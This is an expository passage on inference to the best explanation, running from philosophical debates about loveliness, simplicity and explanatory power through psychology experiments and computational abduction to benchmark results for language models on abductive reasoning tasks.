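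His main example is the nineteenth-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease of women who had just given birth. Nearly all the cases in his hospital came from the first of its two maternity wards. Semmelweis asked why women caught the fever in that ward rather than the second, which let him discard any proposed cause that was the same in both. He noticed that medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only. When he had the students disinfect their hands, the difference between the wards disappeared. The infection hypothesis then explained two contrasts, one between the wards and one between the periods before and after disinfection. It was lovelier than its rivals, and Semmelweis also judged it likelier.

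A critic can accept all this and still deny that explanation guided Semmelweis. In John Stuart Mill's method of difference, an investigator compares cases that are alike in all respects but one and treats that difference as the cause. Semmelweis could have followed this method without thinking about understanding. Lipton replies that if scientists didn't choose hypotheses for their loveliness, it would be a strange coincidence that the ones they judge likely are so often lovely. This reply is an inference to the best explanation, so it is open to the same charge of circularity as Boyd's argument. It also concerns only how scientists reason, not whether they are right to reason that way.

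Elliott objected in 2021 that two explanations can be equally lovely even when one does worse on the virtues. Dellsén recounts her example of two explanations for why we can see very distant stars. One is that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has always travelled through empty space at the same speed. The other, inspired by creationism, is that the universe is less than 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Elliott argues that either explanation, if true, would make the starlight equally comprehensible. But the creationist hypothesis fits badly with background knowledge, and it needs a changing speed of light adjusted to give the right answer. One could reply on Lipton's behalf that a slowing of light would itself be mysterious, so the second explanation provides less understanding. That reply is hard to assess because Lipton never said in detail what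 makes one explanation provide more understanding than another. The virtues are also vague, but there is more to discuss when comparing explanations by them.

### Scope, simplicity and truth

The case for treating scope as a sign of truth is fairly good. William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that theories supported by very different kinds of fact had a strong record. But physicists later replaced some of his best examples, including Newton's law of gravitation.

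A better argument uses probabilities. Compare Darwin's theory with the theory that God created separate species for each region. Suppose the two are initially equally probable and explain regional differences between species equally well, but only Darwin's theory explains the similarity between hands and wings. Suppose also that, given the regional differences, this similarity is 50 per cent probable on Darwin's theory and 5 per cent probable on the rival. Observing it then multiplies the odds in Darwin's favour by ten. Another regional difference would have helped much less, because both theories already lead us to expect one.

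Van Fraassen would answer, correctly, that the laws of probability don't require anyone to choose figures like these. The argument also needs a judgment about what each theory leads us to expect, and that judgment doesn't come from probability theory, though few biologists would dispute it in Darwin's case.

Simplicity has weaker support, except in the rare case where one theory is just the other with something added. A general preference for theories that posit less seems to assume that the world contains few things, which nobody can know in advance. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, thought simplicity was useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology".

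Marc Lange suggested in 2022 that whether simplicity makes an explanation more credible depends on the kind of case. If devices in someone's home have usually stopped working because of a single faulty component, she has some reason to expect a single fault when the remote control fails. On this view, simplicity is a guide to truth only where people have some evidence that the true explanations tend to be simple.

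### A measure of explanatory power

In *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach and Sprenger (2011) tried to measure one virtue of a good explanation, how much less surprising it makes the evidence. For example, a geologist may explain deformed layers of bedrock by a prehistoric earthquake because the deformations would be less surprising if one had occurred.

They wrote down seven conditions that a measure of this kind should satisfy. For instance, a hypothesis should score zero if it makes the evidence neither more nor less probable, and the better it explains E, the worse it should explain the absence of E. They proved that only one formula satisfies all seven:

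power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not-E)]

The result runs from −1, when H rules E out, to 1, when H guarantees E.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a rash. A common infection affects 200 of the patients and gives 60 of them the rash. A rare disease affects 10 others and gives 9 of them the rash. The remaining 31 rashes have other causes.

| | Common infection | Rare disease |
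|---|---|---|
| Probability if the patient has a rash | 60/100 = 0.60 | 9/100 = 0.09 |
| Probability if the patient has no rash | 140/900 = 0.156 | 1/900 = 0.001 |
| Explanatory power | 0.59 | 0.98 |

The rare disease is the more powerful explanation of the rash because nearly everyone who has the disease gets a rash. But a doctor who sees a rash and knows nothing else about the patient should suspect the common infection, which is more than six times as probable. The more powerful explanation can also be the less probable one when it contains the other. If smoking and asbestos both contributed to a woman's lung cancer, citing both explains the cancer more powerfully than citing smoking alone. But as Roche and Sober point out, it is less probable that she smoked and was exposed to asbestos than that she smoked.

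They also note that, for a given piece of evidence, this measure ranks hypotheses only by how probable each makes the evidence, which Bayes' rule already accounts for through the likelihoods.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a rival measure in 1960, the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E). For a single piece of evidence, it ranks hypotheses the same way as Schupbach and Sprenger's measure, but the two differ when an irrelevant fact is added to the evidence. For example, Einstein's theory of atoms explains Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles suspended in a liquid. On Good's measure, the theory explains the combination of Brownian motion and the mating season of the American green tree frog as well as it explains Brownian motion alone. Schupbach and Sprenger find this unacceptable, and their measure gives the combination a lower score.

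An explanation's score doesn't always fall far when the evidence includes facts it doesn't explain. Suppose the evidence is that the patient has a rash and was born on a Tuesday. One patient in seven was born on a Tuesday, regardless of health. The common infection's score drops from 0.59 to 0.51. Adding more irrelevant facts brings the score closer to 0.5 but never below it, even though the infection explains almost none of them.

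Roche and Sober's main complaint is that all measures of this type neglect depth. One explanation of why a window broke is that a baseball hit it at 65 miles an hour. A fuller explanation adds that someone threw the ball. Roche and Sober think the fuller one explains more, but the measures can never score it higher, because once we know how fast the ball hit the window, the throw makes the breakage no more probable. Similarly, in the opium example, if having a dormitive power guarantees that opium puts people to sleep, then this explanation gets a perfect score despite providing almost no understanding.

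Schupbach and Sprenger claimed only that their measure captures one familiar sense of explanatory power, and it seems to do that reasonably well. But it comes closer to measuring predictive success than loveliness. They also asked whether it matched people's judgments, and when Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori proposed an alternative, Schupbach and Sprenger defended their measure partly with experimental data.

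### One disease or two

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested whether people treat simpler explanations as more probable. Participants acted as doctors to an alien with two symptoms, which could have been caused by a single disease or by two diseases that caused one symptom each. Because the diseases were fictional, participants could not draw on medical knowledge, and Lombrozo could make either explanation more probable by changing how common each disease was. In one version, 24 students in the Boston area diagnosed a patient from a population of 750 aliens.

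In the first of Lombrozo's four experiments, people preferred the simpler explanation when other things were equal, and also preferred the more probable one. In later experiments, participants had to choose between a simpler explanation and a more probable one. They did not favour an explanation with two diseases until it was about four times as probable as one with a single disease. Those who favoured simplicity also remembered the simpler explanation as more common than it had been.

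An example with invented numbers shows the errors this bias could cause. Suppose that 50 of the 750 aliens have the single disease, that 75 others have both of the other two, and that all 125 have the same two symptoms. The two-disease explanation is then 1.5 times as probable as the single-disease one, well short of four times. A doctor with the typical bias would diagnose the single disease in all 125 patients and be wrong in 60 per cent of cases. If she also misremembered how common the diseases were, that mistake would affect her next diagnosis.

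The same preference can be reasonable when nobody has provided figures. If each of three diseases independently affects one person in a hundred, any one of them is a hundred times as common as any pair. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people use simplicity as a clue to probabilities they don't know. Lombrozo had similarly concluded from her experiments that people use simplicity to assign prior probabilities when they lack unambiguous information about them. On this view, her participants were applying a useful rule of thumb but kept giving it some weight after they had better information.

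*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) distinguishes two ways to measure an explanation's simplicity, counting all of its causes or counting only the causes it leaves unexplained. If one disease causes another, an explanation that cites both contains two causes but leaves only one unexplained, so on the second measure it is as simple as an explanation that cites a single disease. The distinction matters for judging whether people's preference for simplicity is a mistake, because two diseases may quite often occur together when one causes the other.

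The preference also depends on how the causes produce their effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each read a simple and a complex explanation. Participants preferred the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in the alien diagnoses. The preference was modest when either one cause or two acting together could produce a single effect. With another causal structure, participants favoured the complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, attribute such mixed results to opposing rules of thumb that favour simplicity and complexity. So Lombrozo's factor of four is better understood as a finding about her kind of task than as a general measure of how people weigh simplicity against probability.

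### Guessing the urn

In the alien experiments, people chose between explanations. Jonah Schupbach's urn experiment let researchers study how explanatory judgments affect changes in belief. Participants watched draws from an urn, judged how well each hypothesis about its contents explained the draws, and estimated how probable each hypothesis was.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two urns, and urn A is twice as likely as urn B to yield a black ball. After one black ball is drawn, a Bayesian would give A a probability of 2/3. Someone who also favors A because it is the better explanation might give it 3/4.

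Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, describe a new analysis of the data from this experiment. They tried to predict each participant's stated probabilities from the objectively correct ones, then tested whether adding the participant's ratings of the explanations improved the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explanatory considerations tended to influence people's updates and pull them away from Bayes' rule. This influence resembles the bonus that Douven defends for the best explanation, although people may well not follow his formula.

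Departing from Bayes' rule did not necessarily make participants less accurate. Douven reported in 2016 that those who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate by a standard scoring rule. Someone who applied Bayes' rule correctly to these urns could expect to do at least as well as anyone else, but the comparison was among actual participants. The correlation alone doesn't establish why some were more accurate. If many of them changed their minds too little after each draw, a push toward the better explanation would have corrected part of the error. Or the people who paid closest attention to the draws may have both relied more on explanation and made better estimates.

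Like Douven's simulated coin tosses, the urn task is an unusually favourable setting for inference to the best explanation. Participants knew what the possible explanations were, so they did not face the problem of a bad lot, in which the true explanation is missing from the candidates. They could also use each new draw to correct a mistake.

Outside such tasks, people may be more cautious about accepting the best explanation available. In 2018, Douven and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence that people, at least in some contexts, follow something like the threshold rule, accepting the best explanation only if it is also good enough. That would offer some protection against bad lots, but only if people's sense of "good enough" is reasonably accurate. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in June 2025 still described experimental work on which rule people follow as mostly lacking.

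The type of explanation people are given can also affect what they infer about new cases. Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne reported in 2014 that people's willingness to extend a property from one class of things to another depended on whether the property had been explained by the parts and processes that produced it or by its purpose.

### Explaining what has not happened

People can also explain events that may never happen. In a 1991 review of studies on this, Derek Koehler found that people who can think of an explanation for a possible event tend to overestimate how likely it is.

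The woman in the kitchen knew the crumbs were there, so a good explanation of them could tell her something about the night before. A possible event hasn't happened, so there is nothing to explain yet. Suppose someone describes how a candidate might win an election, and their estimate of the candidate's chances rises from 50 to 60 per cent, though they have learned nothing about the voters. If they had instead described how the candidate might lose, the same tendency might have raised their estimate of a defeat to 60 per cent, and the two estimates can't both be right.

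People can invent a plausible route to almost any outcome, so imagining one is usually weak evidence that the outcome will occur. It can sometimes be informative, as when a person who believed an event impossible discovers a way it could happen.

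## Programs that compute explanations

To make a computer infer the midnight snack, a programmer must first write down what the woman in the kitchen left unwritten: what she knew about her housemates, which explanations she would consider, and what would make one better than another. Researchers have built programs that infer explanations since the 1970s, mostly to diagnose diseases and faulty machines, and later to explain the outputs of other programs.

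### Abduction as a logic problem

Logicians describe an abduction problem by a theory T, which holds the background knowledge, a list of permitted assumptions, and an observation O. An explanation is a set H of permitted assumptions that meets these conditions:

- T and H are consistent, so H doesn't contradict what is already known.
- T and H together entail O, so O has to be true if they are.
- H is minimal, so no smaller part of H would do the job alone.

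Suppose T contains the rules that rain makes the grass wet, that a sprinkler makes the grass wet, and that rain makes the road wet. The permitted assumptions are rain and sprinkler, and the observations are that the grass and the road are wet. The set {sprinkler} doesn't explain why the road is wet. The sets {rain} and {rain, sprinkler} both entail the two observations, but the larger set isn't minimal because rain alone is enough. If the only observation had been that the grass was wet, {rain} and {sprinkler} would both have been minimal explanations, and the definition doesn't rank one above the other.

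Without the consistency condition, any contradiction would explain every observation, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement. The program also needs the list of permitted assumptions, because if it could assume anything, it could explain the wet grass by assuming that the grass is wet, which is uninformative.

Minimality is a safe form of simplicity, since {rain, sprinkler} only adds an assumption to {rain}. Some programs select the explanation with the fewest assumptions even when the alternatives contain different assumptions. These programs can choose one rare cause over two common ones, as Lombrozo's participants tended to do with the aliens.

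Entailment is a demanding condition. If rain usually but not always wets the grass, rain doesn't entail that the grass is wet, so by this definition it doesn't explain why the grass is wet. A designer can get around this by permitting another assumption, such as that the rain was heavy enough.

### Abductive logic programs

Abductive logic programming turns the definition into something a computer can run. The designer supplies a program of if-then rules, a list of abducible predicates (the kinds of statement the system may assume without proof) and integrity constraints, which forbid certain combinations of statements. For example, if the program includes the fact that the sun was shining, and a constraint forbids rain while the sun shines, the sprinkler is the only remaining explanation for wet grass.

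A small program about the bacterium *E. coli* shows the steps. Under its rules, the bacterium can feed on the sugar lactose if it makes two enzymes, and it makes each enzyme if the gene for it is switched on. Both genes are on if glucose is low and lactose is high, or if both sugars are at a medium level. Only statements about sugar levels are abducible. A constraint allows each sugar just one level at a time.

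The system works backwards from the observation that the bacterium is feeding on lactose. Feeding requires the enzymes, the enzymes require the genes, and the genes require certain amounts of sugar to switch on. No rule proves anything about those amounts, so the system assumes them and checks the result against the constraint. It finds two explanations, one for each condition. It can't explain one gene's activity by low glucose and the other's by medium glucose, because the constraint forbids assuming both. If the designer adds a rule that low glucose goes with a low temperature, a normal temperature reading rules out the low-glucose explanation. This is close to Peirce's view that a hypothesis should lead to a test.

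The same programs can make plans. If the designer gives a program a goal instead of an observation, the assumptions it returns are conditions that would bring about the goal.

### Covering the symptoms

*A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems* (Reggia, Nau and Wang, 1983) introduced a now established approach to medical diagnosis based on set covering, the mathematical problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item on a list. The items are the patient's symptoms, and each set contains the symptoms that one disorder can cause. The method allows for patients with several disorders at once.

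As Peng and Reggia (1986), in *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, define the simplest version, a problem consists of the possible disorders, the possible symptoms, a record of which disorders can cause which symptoms, and the symptoms actually present. Take a toy example:

| Disorder | Symptoms it can cause |
|---|---|
| Flu | fever, cough |
| Allergy | rash, sneezing |
| Measles | fever, cough, rash |

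A patient has a fever and a rash. Measles alone can explain both symptoms, and so can flu and allergy together. Measles and flu together can also explain them, but flu is redundant because measles already explains both.

A program that looks for the fewest disorders will return only measles. One that only removes redundant disorders will also keep flu and allergy together. Suppose that one person in 50 has flu, one in 20 has an allergy, and one in 100,000 has measles. If flu and allergies are independent, one person in 1,000 has both, which makes the pair a hundred times as common as measles. Looking for the fewest disorders would therefore have ruled out the probable answer. Peng and Reggia examined criteria for the plausibility of a diagnosis and identified when each was or wasn't appropriate.

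### Faults without symptoms

Set covering needs a record of the effects of each disorder. Nobody has such a record for a newly designed machine, but its engineers know how it should work. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, showed how to diagnose faults from that knowledge alone.

His example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has five gates: X₁ and X₂, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1; A₁ and A₂, each of which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1; and O₁, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The description of the circuit specifies how each gate behaves if it is not abnormal and how the gates are connected. X₁ and A₁ receive the first two digits. X₂ and A₂ receive the third digit and the output of X₁. O₁ receives the outputs of A₁ and A₂.

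Given the digits 1, 0 and 1, the circuit should output a sum digit of 0 from X₂ and a carry digit of 1 from O₁, since 1 + 0 + 1 is 10 in binary. Instead it outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0, which contradicts the assumption that every gate is normal. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of gates that removes the contradiction when they are assumed abnormal and all the others normal.

One can find the diagnoses by first looking for conflicts, which are sets of gates that can't all be working. X₁ and X₂ form a conflict, because if both worked the sum would be right. X₁, A₂ and O₁ form another, because if all three worked the carry would be right. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one gate from every conflict. The three here are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}. An engineer can narrow them down by measuring the output of X₁. A reading of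 0 would show that X₁ is broken, while a reading of 1 would leave the two pairs.

This is weaker than logical abduction. A broken X₁ is consistent with the wrong outputs but doesn't entail them, because the description doesn't specify what a broken gate does. The method can therefore diagnose a gate that fails in a way nobody has seen before, but it may also accept a fault that could never physically produce those outputs. Reiter's framework lets designers exclude some of these cases by adding what they know about faults, for instance that a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted.

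### Interpreting a sentence

In the early 1990s, Jerry Hobbs and colleagues applied abduction to language with a method they called weighted abduction. They treated understanding a text as explaining why it would be true. The program tries to prove the text's content from what the listener already knows, and fills gaps in the proof with assumptions. Each assumption adds a penalty, and the proof with the lowest total penalty becomes the interpretation.

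Suppose the program reads the text "Ann picked up an umbrella. Ben put on his boots." It assigns a cost of 10 to assuming either statement without explanation, so the cost of assuming both is 20. It also has a rule that if it is raining and Ann is going out, Ann picks up an umbrella, and a similar rule for Ben and his boots. Each condition in a rule has a weight of 0.6, so the cost of assuming it is 0.6 times the cost of assuming the statement it helps to explain.

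Explaining Ann's umbrella by rain and an outing scores 6 + 6 = 12, which is worse than leaving it unexplained. The same is true of Ben's boots. But if one rainfall explains both, the program counts the rain only once, and the total for the rain and the two outings is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. This is the lowest total of any reading, so the program connects the two sentences, neither of which mentions the weather. The preference for unification, which philosophers have had trouble defining, comes here from counting a shared assumption only once.

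The result depends heavily on the weights. If each weight were 0.7, the connected reading would have a cost of 21, and the program would treat the sentences as unrelated. A designer can give costs a clearer meaning by setting each one to the negative logarithm of the assumption's probability. In base 10, an assumption with a probability of 1/10 then has a cost of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a cost of 3. If the two are independent, their joint probability is 1/10,000, which matches their total cost of 4. The set of assumptions with the lowest total cost is then the most probable one.

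### Two meanings of "most probable"

Programs that work with probabilities often use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any full set of values for the variables.

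A Bayesian network allows two definitions of the best explanation. The most probable explanation (MPE) is the most probable assignment of values to all the variables, given the evidence. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis is the most probable assignment to only the variables of interest, with probabilities summed over the possible values of the others.

These can disagree. Suppose a machine has stopped and the cause is either H₁, a faulty pump, or H₂, a faulty valve. The network also includes the level of water in the tank, which the mechanic doesn't know and has no interest in. Given the evidence, the possible cases are:

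| Fault | Water level | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| H₁ (pump) | low | 0.2 |
| H₁ (pump) | medium | 0.2 |
| H₁ (pump) | high | 0.2 |
| H₂ (valve) | low | 0.4 |

The most probable explanation (MPE) is a faulty valve with a low tank, which has a probability of 0.4. But the pump is faulty in three of the cases, and their probabilities add up to 0.6, so the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice of faulty part is the pump. A mechanic who can replace only one part should replace the pump.

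The MPE also depends on how finely the designer divided the possibilities. If the network had lacked a variable for the water level, the pump would have been a single case with a probability of 0.6, and that case would have been the MPE. Weisberg had the same difficulty when he tried to assign priors to the burglar and the housemates.

Park and Darwiche (2004) point out in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that people often use the MPE as a substitute for the MAP in diagnosis, even though it usually gives the wrong answer about which parts have failed. Choosing the most likely state of each part separately doesn't work either. If exactly one of three parts is broken, and each is equally likely to be the broken one, then each part has a two-thirds chance of working. A program that chose the most likely state of each part would therefore report no faults,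 even though one part is broken.

### The cost of finding the best explanation

The obvious way to find the best explanation is to try every combination of hypotheses. In diagnosis, 30 possible disorders give about a billion combinations, which a computer can handle, but 60 give about a billion billion. The question is whether a better method can avoid this growth.

Many versions of abduction probably have no method that solves every case quickly. Tom Bylander and colleagues showed in 1991 that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard in general. A method that always did this quickly would also solve thousands of other problems, in scheduling, logistics and elsewhere, for which nobody has found a fast general method. *The computational complexity of abduction* (Josephson and Josephson, 1994), a later version of that work, identifies several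 sources of the difficulty. A program may have to choose between incompatible hypotheses. Hypotheses may also cancel each other's effects, as when one disease raises a patient's temperature and another lowers it. The program must also find the most plausible combination, not just any that explains the data. The chapter describes a restricted class of problems that a program can solve efficiently.

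Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob analyzed theories that can contain any statement of propositional logic in 1995. They found, according to the summary in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), that deciding whether an observation has any explanation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The extra difficulty comes from checking the candidates. To confirm that {rain} explains the wet road, a program must establish that the theory and the assumption are consistent and that they entail the observation, and both checks are hard when the theory is complicated. Searching through the candidates would still be hard even if a computer could do every check instantly.

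Designers can restrict the theory to simple rules, but this often leaves the problem hard. Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1990 that for theories made of if-then rules, a program can in some cases find an explanation quickly, but finding one that includes a particular hypothesis is still NP-hard (recounted in Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*). A doctor who asks whether the symptoms have an explanation involving measles may therefore be asking a much harder question than one who asks for any explanation. Nordh and Zanuttini (2005), in *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard*, studied a wide range of restricted languages. Assuming, as is usual, that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, they found only one kind of language that makes abduction easy, and it can express little more than that two statements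 have the same truth value or opposite ones.

Probabilities don't make the problem easier. Park and Darwiche compare three tasks, here in the form of asking whether a probability exceeds some threshold:

| Task | What it requires | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | searching through the complete cases | NP-complete |
| Probability of the evidence | adding up the cases that fit it | PP-complete |
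| MAP | searching through hypotheses, adding up cases for each one | NP^PP-complete |

Computer scientists think it very unlikely that any two of these classes are the same, and the MAP's class contains the other two. Calculating the MPE is easy on polytrees, networks in which at most one path connects any two variables. The MAP remains NP-complete even there, and Park and Darwiche prove that no efficient method can guarantee a useful approximation. This helps explain why people settle for the MPE, which answers a different question but which a program can often calculate in time.

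All these results concern the worst case. Many real problems are much easier, and modern solvers handle some very large ones. If a mechanic cares about only two or three parts, a program can calculate the probability of every combination of them. Where that isn't feasible, Park and Darwiche suggest local search, which starts from a guess and keeps making small changes that improve it. In their experiments it often found accurate answers, but it isn't guaranteed to. The same limits apply to any reasoner, so a physician who diagnoses a complicated patient in minutes is either solving a problem whose structure makes it easier or not reliably finding the best explanation.

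### Explaining a classifier's output

The programs so far explain a patient, a circuit or a text. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies logical abduction to the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The theory T is the classifier itself, translated into mathematical constraints. The observation is the classifier's output for a given input, and the permitted assumptions are the values of that input's features. An explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee that output, whatever values the other features take.

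For example, a classifier might output 1 only if at least one of its two input numbers is positive. To explain its output for the numbers 3 and 2, the algorithm goes through the features one at a time. It first lets the 3 vary and uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, to check whether the output could change. It couldn't, because the second number is still positive, so the algorithm drops the 3. It then lets the 2 vary as well. Now both numbers could be negative and the output could change, so the algorithm keeps the 2. The explanation is that the second number is 2. If the algorithm had started with the second number, it would have reported that the first number is 3, which is also a correct explanation.

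Finding a minimal explanation takes one call to the solver per feature, but finding the explanation with the fewest features can take exponentially many. Ignatiev and colleagues tested both tasks on small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, and on tables of data with 9 to 32 features. With their better solver, computing a minimal explanation took less than a second on average. Minimal explanations contained 60.5 per cent of the features, averaged over the datasets, though for some inputs the algorithm couldn't drop any. The smallest possible explanations averaged 52.6 per cent, but the program did not finish computing them for three of the twelve datasets within the half hour allowed for each.

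One dataset recorded how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the networks predicted each member's party from those votes. For one Republican's record, the explanations of four separately trained networks' predictions contained three to five votes each. An earlier method's explanation for the same record contained nine. Ignatiev and colleagues call the difference impressive, but the earlier method was explaining a different classifier, so the shorter explanations may only mean that these networks' output depended on fewer votes.

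Images were harder to explain. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, a minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average and included 64 per cent of the 784 pixels. When the algorithm went through the pixels from top left to bottom right, it dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that the resulting explanation is logically correct but gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave explanations they considered better. The explanations are probably so large partly because the solver has to exclude every way of filling in the missing pixels that would change the output, including patterns of noise that no one would write.

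Unlike the conclusions of the other abductions described so far, these explanations are guaranteed to be correct if the constraints accurately describe the classifier and the solver makes no mistakes. The woman in the kitchen doesn't know whether anyone had a snack, but the algorithm is given the value of every feature. All of its candidates are therefore true, and it only has to find which of them are enough to determine the output.

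The method establishes a fact about inputs and outputs, though. Two networks that gave the same output for every possible input would have the same explanations, even if they computed those outputs in completely different ways. If someone could apply the method to the chatbot that ranked the job applicants, it would identify details of the applications that were enough to determine the ranking, but not which activations produced it. The result would not be a self-explanation either, because the model being explained takes no part in producing it.

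### Who supplies the hypotheses

Suppose a burst water main has soaked both the lawn and the road. The rain and sprinkler program will still return {rain}, the only minimal explanation its theory allows. Its reasoning is correct, but its permitted assumptions don't include a burst water main. This is another case of the bad lot problem, which a faster or more careful search wouldn't solve.

All the programs in this section depend on a list of this kind. The list consists of the abducible predicates in an abductive logic program, the disorders in set covering, and the variables and their possible values in a Bayesian network. The programs can combine items in ways nobody anticipated, so a list of 30 disorders may yield a diagnosis that no doctor has ever made, but they can't add new items to the list.

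Reiter's method comes closest to an exception, because "abnormal" covers every way a gate could fail, including ways no engineer has thought of. But he treats the wiring as part of the fixed description. If a stray drop of solder connects two wires, the program either diagnoses a working gate as faulty or finds no diagnosis.

If nothing on the list could account for the observation, a logical program returns no explanation, and its designer learns that something is missing. The designer gets no such warning about the burst water main, because rain accounts for everything the program has been told. Language models are less confined to a list, since they can generate candidates that nobody wrote down for them. However, Salimi and colleagues note that many tests of the models' abduction still only require them to choose from a fixed set.

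## How well language models reason to explanations

A language model draws its candidate explanations from patterns in its training text and then chooses among them. The candidates can be a "bad lot" that doesn't include the true explanation, because the model may never generate a cause that its training text rarely connects with the observation. It will usually offer some other explanation without any sign that something is missing.

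### What the tests ask for

To test selection, researchers supply the candidates. The best-known test is ART, a collection of very short stories that Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published in 2020. Each item has two observations and two hypotheses about what happened in between. An invented item in that format:

> Observation 1: Dana left her bicycle outside the library.
> Observation 2: Dana walked home in a bad mood.
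> Hypothesis 1: Someone stole the bicycle.
> Hypothesis 2: Dana found the book she wanted.

The model answers "1" or "2", so guessing would get half the items right. Dana may well have found her book, but that wouldn't explain her mood.

In generation tasks, the model writes the explanation itself. In one story from the UNcommonsense dataset, the narrator goes dancing with friends for the first time, dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. The model must explain why the friends keep inviting the narrator along. The sample answer is that they found the dancing hilarious, but many other answers would also work, so researchers can't score this task by matching text. They ask a judge, often another language model, whether the new explanation is better than one a person wrote.

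Rule-based tasks don't need a judge because a program can check the answers. The model receives some facts and rules, plus a statement that doesn't follow from them, and has to supply a missing fact that would make it follow. Suppose the rules are that rain wets the grass and so does a sprinkler, and the statement is that the grass is wet. Some tasks accept a single missing fact, such as "it rained." Others require every fact that would be enough by itself, so a model that gives only that answer gets no credit because it left out the sprinkler.

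### Choosing and proposing

Salimi and colleagues ran eleven models on nine datasets for their 2026 survey. The smallest was a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, and the newest was GPT-5.4. These are GPT-5.4's scores for selection, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| ART (what happened in between) | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| e-CARE (the cause of an event) | 88.0 | 92.0 |
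| DDXPlus (the right diagnosis ranked first) | 79.8 | no figure |
| True Detective (long mysteries) | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 60.8 | 92.1 |

The models did well when the evidence fitted into a sentence or two and much worse when the clues were spread through a story. On the murder mysteries, the older GPT-4o beat GPT-5.4 but scored 68 per cent, far below the human average.

Generation scores varied even more. GPT-5.4 supplied the missing fact in 99.6 per cent of problems from AbductionRules, which asks for one. On ProofWriter, which asks for all of them, it got the full set right in only 21.5 per cent of problems, but scored 61.6 with partial credit. On UNcommonsense, the judge preferred its explanations to the crowd-written ones in 84 per cent of cases.

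The clearest comparison between the two stages comes from medical diagnosis. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis in its top three in 98.7 per cent of cases when it ranked a list of candidates, but in only 63 per cent when it had to name three without a list. For the smallest model, the figures were 70 and 32 per cent. So a model often fails to produce a diagnosis that it would have ranked highly on a list. The gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between the stages, because three random guesses from a short list will sometimes include the right diagnosis.

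Results on the everyday tasks are harder to interpret. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, found that average accuracy on ART fell from 84.5 per cent when models chose an explanation to 38.2 per cent when they wrote one. But in the survey, a judge accepted 94 per cent of the explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote for ART. The models differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The survey's judge decided whether an explanation was valid, while the later study's judge compared it with a single reference answer. "Dana's bicycle had a flat tyre" would pass the first check but probably fail the second. Neither score for written explanations is directly comparable with the percentage of correct choices.

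### Abduction compared with deduction

The survey also pooled results from three earlier papers that tested models on more than one type of reasoning. Median accuracy was 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. Models that did well on deduction often did badly on abduction. However, the problems came from different datasets, so the abductive ones may have been harder, and most of the models are now old. Earlier findings also conflict. Salimi and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found abduction the easiest of the three for language models, and a 2025 study in which models were good at deduction but struggled with abduction.

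A fairer comparison would use the same material for both, as *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) did by rearranging simple arguments. One of its abduction problems gives the rule that everything that was in the bag is white, and the observation that these balls are white. The model chooses one of three hypotheses: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation. The right answer is that they were in the bag, since this and the rule together imply that they are white.

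Now reverse the rule, so that all white things were in the bag. It follows by deduction that the balls were in the bag. But that no longer accounts for their being white, so the right answer is "neither". Swapping the observation and the hypothesis turns each abduction problem into a deduction problem. Abe and colleagues built 216 of each and gave them to four models, with and without eight worked examples. These are the percentages correct for the two strongest:

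| | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 41.7 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 28.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, with examples | 75.5 | 84.7 |

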